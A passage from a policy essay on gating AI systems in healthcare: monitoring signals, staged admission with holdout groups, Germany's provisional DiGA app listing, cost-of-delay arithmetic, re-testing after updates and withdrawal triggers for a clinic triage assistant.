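| Signal | What the clinics could watch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
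| Outputs | Share of patients told to wait | Advice that gets worse while the share stays the same |
| Inputs | Patients' ages and the symptoms they report | Familiar symptoms becoming more dangerous |
| Confidence | How sure the assistant is of its advice | Mistakes it makes confidently |
| Disagreement | Cases where a second model gives different advice | Mistakes both models make |
| Daily operations | Complaints and nurses' corrections | Problems nobody has noticed yet |
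| Early outcomes | Hospital admissions in the first week | Harms that appear later |
| Approximate labels | Cases that a simple rule marks as probably urgent | Urgent cases the rule doesn't recognise |

Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online payments from a fraud dataset. When he altered the inputs, the combined signals detected a problem in all five test periods. When he changed which payments counted as fraud but left the inputs alone, they detected it in none.

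Both results are weak evidence of how often monitoring works in practice, because the altered inputs were very different from the originals, and signals calculated only from the inputs and the model's outputs can't detect a change in the labels. The zero is still a useful warning, because staff could not have changed it by watching the dashboard more carefully. Proxy signals can justify a pause or an urgent review, but a lack of alerts shouldn't count as evidence for wider use.

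Solozobov recommends checking real outcomes often enough that the gap between checks is tolerable. Suppose the clinics see 10,000 urgent cases a year and the assistant's miss rate doubles from 4% to 8% without any signal changing. That would add about 33 missed cases a month, so the clinics would have about 45 days to find the problem before it caused 50 extra misses. They count misses over the 30 days after each contact, which leaves about 15 days, so they would need to check a new group of patients about every two weeks, even if every check were certain to detect the change.

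## Deciding on admission, limits and re-testing

After eight months, the clinics could have a good result from an independent trial and still not know whether their nurses are losing practice. If they could only approve the assistant for everyone or reject it, they would have to ignore either the trial result or the lack of evidence about nurses' practice. Intermediate decisions let them use the assistant where the evidence is strong enough while they collect the rest.

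### Four decisions and the evidence for each

| Decision | Independent evaluation | Transfer | Delayed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system failed the pass mark, or the vendor won't give the evaluator access | It failed at a site like the buyer's | There is a credible sign of serious harm |
| Limited use: a small group, with staff checking the output | An outside evaluator found no serious fault in offline tests | It worked with recruited users | Nobody has measured them, but a plan exists |
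| Provisional admission: a random share of users, until a set date | It got through limited use, and an outside trial is running | Several sites have tested it, or a local test has begun | A surrogate suggests benefit, and the trial will measure the late outcome |
| Default use with a holdout group | It met the pass mark in the outside trial | The result holds at the buyer's site, or the range for a new site stays within the pass mark | The late outcome is acceptable, or a well-tested surrogate predicts that it will be |

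The decision should be based on the weakest area of evidence. For example, if an assistant passed an excellent trial in a university town but nobody has tested it in live use with older patients, a retirement community should start with limited use.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone can undo it. *The Evidence Ladder* proposes minimum levels on this basis. Lab tests or checks on past cases are enough for recommendations that people can ignore. Clinic triage with a clear way to override the system needs an independent audit and a monitored pilot. Grading is harder to reverse, so it needs a pilot followed by certification and ongoing review.

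### Leaving time for late outcomes

Staged admission lets the clinics measure late outcomes while some patients still use the nurse line. Suppose enough clinics join to bring in 25,000 contacts a month, a tenth of them urgent. They could proceed like this:

1. In month 1, a random fifth of patients (about 5,000) get the assistant, with the nurse checks and pause rule already described for limited live use.
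2. From month 2, a random half of patients get it under a provisional admission that lapses at the end of month 14. By the middle of month 8, each group has the 8,070 urgent cases that the main trial needs.
3. The clinics keep the groups separate until the last 90-day health scores arrive in month 11. Nurses take their final skills test in month 13.
4. In month 14, the clinics' board reviews all the results. If they are good enough, the assistant becomes the default for everyone except a random 5% of patients.

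If the clinics skipped the third step and gave everyone the assistant in month 8, as soon as it passed the test on missed cases, many patients in the comparison group would start using it before their 90-day scores came in.

An expiry date also works only if the clinics can go back to the nurse line. If they lay off the nurses in month 3, the board will have to choose in month 14 between a bad assistant and no service. The trial budget should therefore cover staffing the nurse line until the board decides.

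### Germany's provisional listing of health apps

Germany has run a national system of provisional admission since 2020. Doctors can prescribe digital health applications, or DiGA, for conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, and public health insurers pay for them. The scheme covers software with or without AI. The regulator, BfArM, has at most three months to assess a DiGA, including its data protection, usability and the evidence that it improves patients' health or care.

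According to the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), an app in a lower risk class can join the list before its maker has proved a benefit. The maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. If it doesn't, BfArM should remove the app. Makers of apps in a higher risk class, IIb, must prove a benefit before the app is listed. Makers set their own price for the first year, and a negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, usually backdated because the trial is still running.

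| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Removed | 16 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 provisional apps with a final decision, 34 (68%) became permanent, though one in five of those 34 did so with a narrower scope. The final share for all 60 will be between 57% and 73%, depending on the ten undecided apps. By September 14, 2026, the list had 50 permanent and 12 provisional apps, and 18 had left it, according to figures in Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*.

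In the industry's *DiGA-Report 2025*, Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026) say the 34 successes confirm that the early studies are a very robust indicator of benefit. That seems too generous, since about a third of the decided apps never became permanent. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, by Stefanova, Skowron and colleagues, found a higher success rate earlier, with 74% of 38 decided apps permanent by early 2025. BfArM then removed seven apps during 2025, the most in any year, and nearly all had been on trial for more than 12 months. If weak products take longer to fail, early success rates will be too high.

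A removal doesn't always mean an app failed its test. *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for the first 11 removals. Six apps lacked evidence of a benefit, one maker could not complete its study, and four makers asked for their apps to be removed. Some of these four may have expected a bad result.

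Permanent listing is also weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. Sippli and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of 21 permanently listed apps. All the studies reported significant medium or large effects, but 21 of them had a high risk of bias in how they measured outcomes, and 15 had a high risk of bias from missing data. Dropout averaged 21.7% in the groups using an app and 11.8% in the comparison groups. In the study of the tinnitus app Kalmeda, the comparison group got access three months into a nine-month programme, so the groups could not be compared for the last six months. A later review by Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)*, found similar weaknesses, including small samples and reliance on patients' own reports.

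The insurers object mainly to the cost. By the end of 2025, makers' prices averaged €544 and negotiated prices €227. Insurers had paid almost €8 million in first-year fees for apps that BfArM later removed, and they have no legal right to a refund for that year. GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing. In August 2026, AOK-Bundesverband called for an end to unregulated prices and for stricter proof of benefit in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). The medical technology association BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and says that opaque or very high requirements also deserve discussion.

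The migraine app sinCephalea shows how a deadline can fail. BfArM listed it in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later after finding no proven benefit. The maker sued, and the court ordered BfArM to restore the app while the case continued. Insurers kept paying the maker's price of €690. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, so the insurers will probably not recover the money it owes them, which could exceed €10 million. The app left the list in January 2026, more than three years after it was first listed.

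Abolishing provisional listing would be excessive, because the problem is largely pricing. The app makers' association, SVDGV, has proposed a set trial price for apps that apply after May 2028. The association assumes 40,000 activations of provisional apps a year and a price gap of about €375 per activation, or €15 million a year. A gate for AI could go further by limiting payment to the vendor's running costs until the evidence arrives.

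Germany also limits how long an app can stay provisional but not how many patients can use it. Having no cap on patients may be tolerable for low-risk apps that patients have to request or a doctor has to prescribe. For a system that reaches people by default, a gate should limit both the provisional period and the number of users.

Since July 2026, makers of permanent apps have had to collect data on how much patients use them and how many stop. They must also survey patients about their satisfaction and health, although patients can decline, as Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) explains. The first usage data are due by April 15, 2027, and the first survey results a year later. GKV-Spitzenverband says that insurers and makers both consider these requirements a disproportionate burden. The data could show that nobody uses an app, but without a comparison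 group they are poor evidence of whether it works better than the alternative, as Lin and colleagues argue about monitoring data in general.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a good system deprives people of its benefits. Suppose a good system produces 1,000 units of benefit a month if everyone has it, a harmful one does 3,000 units of damage, and a six-month study can tell them apart. The units could be hours saved or days of good health.

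If a product lasts 24 months and has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a good product adds 1,000 units of benefit a month while a harmful one removes 3,000, its average effect is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 units a month. Releasing it to everyone without a study yields 24 × 200 = 4,800 units. If everyone waits six months for the study, they get the product only if it is good and use it for 18 months, which yields an average of 0.8 × 1,000 × 18 = 14,400. Releasing it to 10% of people during the study adds 0.1 × 200 × 6 = 120, for a total of 14,520.

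| Chance of harm | Product life | Everyone now, no study | Everyone waits | 10% release during study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 months | 4,800 | 14,400 | 14,520 |
| 5% | 24 months | 19,200 | 17,100 | 17,580 |
| 20% | 8 months | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,720 |

Waiting beats an unchecked release when the harm it prevents over the product's life exceeds the benefits that people lose during the study. With q as the chance of harm and T as the product's life in months, that means:

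q × 3,000 × T > (1 − q) × 1,000 × 6

Over 24 months, the two options are equal when the chance of harm is about 7.7%. Over eight months, they are equal at 20%, because a harmful product has less time to do damage.

An unchecked release does badly partly because nobody finds out about the harm. Suppose instead that 90% of people get the system straight away, the other 10% form a holdout group, and the study runs as before. The totals for the three rows would be 15,480, 21,420 and 2,680, better than any option in the table. As long as the average monthly effect is positive, giving the system to more people during the study raises the total.

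This result depends on quick withdrawal. In the first row, if switching off a harmful system takes two months after the study ends, the 90% and 10% releases both fall to 14,400, the same as waiting. With a longer delay, the 10% release does better than the 90% release. In Germany, the sinCephalea case lasted more than a year after BfArM first removed the app.

The choice between a 10% and a 90% release also depends on knowing the chance of harm. Above 25%, the average monthly effect is negative. The 90% release beats the 10% release by 960 units if the chance is 20%, but trails it by 960 if the chance is 30%. Someone who can't tell a 20% risk from a 30% risk has little to gain on average from the larger release, and should prefer the smaller one if some of the harm is permanent.

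The calculation assumes that the study always reaches the right answer, which requires enough participants. If a group of clinics with 100,000 contacts a year gave the assistant to 10% of patients, it would see only about 500 urgent cases among them in six months. To get enough cases, it would have to pool its results with those of other clinics or release the assistant more widely.

### The case for early release and iteration

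Supporters of early release argue that use reveals problems faster than analysis does. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes how technology companies release limited products, get fast feedback and improve them. Karnofsky wants AI companies to develop their risk-management practices the same way, because thorough research on the risks could take decades. He doesn't argue for releasing products unchecked, but opponents of gates use the same reasoning.

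The argument for early release is strong when harm is unlikely and easy to reverse. In the 5% row, waiting yields 2,100 fewer units than releasing the system to everyone, a difference that could represent patients who went without a useful service. But fast feedback helps only if it measures the right thing, and the user ratings of the GPT-4o update didn't. A holdout group keeps most of the benefit of early release and lets evaluators measure effects that users don't notice.

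Karnofsky's advice also applies to the admission rules. The clinics can judge their first product before the rules are perfect. They can start with a short list of requirements, publish the questions they haven't resolved, and revise the list after each decision, but never during a trial.

### When a new version needs new evidence

Evidence applies to the version of the system that was tested. The amount of re-testing after a change should depend on whether the change could plausibly alter the result. Correcting a typo, for example, should not require repeating the 14-month process.

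Medical-device law lets companies settle some of this in advance. A company can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. The clinics could put their own plan in the contract:

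| Change | Evidence the clinics require |
|---|---|
| New opening hours | An automatic check on 200 standard cases |
| Revised instructions or medical reference documents | A bridging test on recorded messages |
| New underlying model or a noticeably different tone | A bridging test, recruited users and a month of limited use |
| New task or patient group, such as children | A new claim and a full trial |

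A bridging test compares the new version with the one that passed, so that the old evidence can be applied to the new one. Suppose the clinics run both versions on the same 2,000 recorded urgent messages. The new version misses 14 cases that the old one caught, and catches 10 that the old one missed. Its miss rate is therefore 0.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Testing each version on a separate set of 2,000 messages would increase the margin of error from about 0.5 points to about 1.2.

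The clinics then have to combine this result with that of the original trial. If that trial found no difference between the old version and the nurses, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, the new version is an estimated 0.2 points worse than the nurses. The upper limit of that estimate is about 0.97 points, just under the 1 point the clinics allow. If they compared the next version only with this one, the extra uncertainty could push the upper limit past 1 point even if the two versions were equally good. They should therefore compare every new version with the one from the trial and require the vendor to keep that version available.

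The clinics' plan requires live use after the model or tone changes, because recorded messages can't show how patients would react to a different conversation.

Comparisons get harder when the test data change along with the model. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures for medical devices whose makers update them in steps. Burgon and colleagues work at the FDA, but their measures are a research proposal, not agency policy. If S is a performance score, two of the measures are:

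learning = S(new model on new data) − S(old model on new data)

potential = S(old model on old data) − S(old model on new data)

The change in a device's reported score after an update equals learning minus potential. Learning is the updated model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the same data. Potential is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data. Suppose the reported score rises from 0.6 on the old data to 0.8 on the new data. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the score rose only because the new cases were easier. If the old model still scores 0.6 on the new data, learning is 0.2 and the whole improvement comes from the update.

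Retention is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier datasets, with more weight on recent ones. With three earlier datasets, the version that Burgon and colleagues tested would use weights of about 51%, 31% and 19%, from newest to oldest. A model that scored 0.90 on the two newest and 0.70 on the oldest would have a retention of 0.86. If the oldest dataset came from a clinic that still uses the device, a reader who saw only the average would miss a serious loss, so the evaluator should also report the score on each dataset.

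Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on an X-ray model, using simulated changes in the mix of patients. In one experiment, where only the model's final layer could change, performance gradually fell while retention stayed fairly stable. The model was therefore failing to adapt to new patients rather than forgetting what it had learned from earlier ones. The measures helped identify the cause of the decline, but they don't establish how much loss a gate should allow.

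### Models that change faster than outcomes arrive

A serious objection to long studies is that newer versions may replace the tested one before the results arrive, as with GPT-4o. In the eight-month example, a 10% release during the study was only 120 units better than waiting or releasing the product unchecked.

But a finding can remain useful after the version tested has been replaced. If a bridging test shows that the result carries over to two successors, each lasting eight months, the finding is useful for 24 months. The calculation then looks like the first row of the table, where the study adds nearly 10,000 units compared with an unchecked release.

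Some effects depend more on the product's design than on its version. A maths tutor that gives away answers is likely to reduce practice whichever model it uses. The school authority could keep the same holdout schools for a year while the other schools get each approved update. This would measure the effect of using a regularly updated tutor, which is what the authority has to decide on. It wouldn't show which update caused a problem, so the authority should record the dates of each version and keep the old versions.

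If neither approach works, the buyer can ask the vendor to keep one version unchanged for a year, except for security fixes. Customers would miss some improvements, which could be worth it when there is a 20% chance of harm but usually wouldn't be for a low-risk tool.

### The burden on small developers

A large company can spread the cost of a trial over millions of users, while a small one may run out of money before the result arrives. In Germany, nine makers of digital health apps (DiGA) had declared insolvency by the end of 2025. Only six new apps joined the DiGA list that year, and Meskendahl and Bachmann blame growing regulatory demands. Pharma Deutschland's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) stärken statt ausbremsen* (2026) cites a survey showing economic pressure on makers and calls for reliable payment and less bureaucracy. These groups represent companies that would benefit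 from looser rules, but the insolvencies suggest the pressure is real.

Lower standards would be a poor remedy, because a harmful product poses the same risk to patients whatever the size of its maker. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests shared templates, pooled test suites and open sets of difficult cases. Joint funding by buyers would help more. If 40 clinics split the cost of an €800,000 trial, each pays €20,000 and the start-up pays nothing. The clinics should also publish their requirements before the start-up begins development, because when rules are unclear, companies pay for studies that turn out not to count.

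### When to withdraw a system

Default use should remain conditional on later results. Konrad and colleagues recommend setting four things before release: the thresholds, the incidents that trigger action, a named person who decides, and how quickly that person must act. The clinics might agree on these triggers:

| Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death or serious injury that clinicians think the assistant's advice probably caused | Nurses take over that type of case while clinicians investigate | Same day |
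| More missed urgent cases than the agreed weekly limit, two weeks running | Pause the assistant at the affected clinics | 24 hours |
| The holdout comparison shows, with 95% confidence, over 1 point more missed cases than the nurse line | Withdraw the assistant | One week |
| The vendor changed the model or instructions without notice | Return to the approved version, or to nurses | Same day |
| More than 5% of conversations fall outside the approved use | Block those uses | One week |
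| The expiry date passes without the required evidence | Permission ends automatically | That day |

The clinics' medical director could decide whether to pause the assistant, and the board whether to withdraw it. Neither should need the vendor's consent, and the contract should say that the assistant stays off during any dispute. The vendor could still go to court, as sinCephalea's maker did, but a clear contract would weaken its case.

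Most triggers should lead to a pause because false alarms are common. A weekly check that wrongly signals a problem 5% of the time has a 93% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row lowers that to about 11%, but delays the response by a week. The first trigger has no such requirement because the response to a death shouldn't wait for a second one.

The clinics also have to decide what they will go back to if they withdraw the current version of the assistant. Any older version they keep as a backup should have passed the full trial, so that they don't restore one with the same fault, as OpenAI did. They should also keep enough nurses to answer every patient during the switch, and practise the switch once a year.
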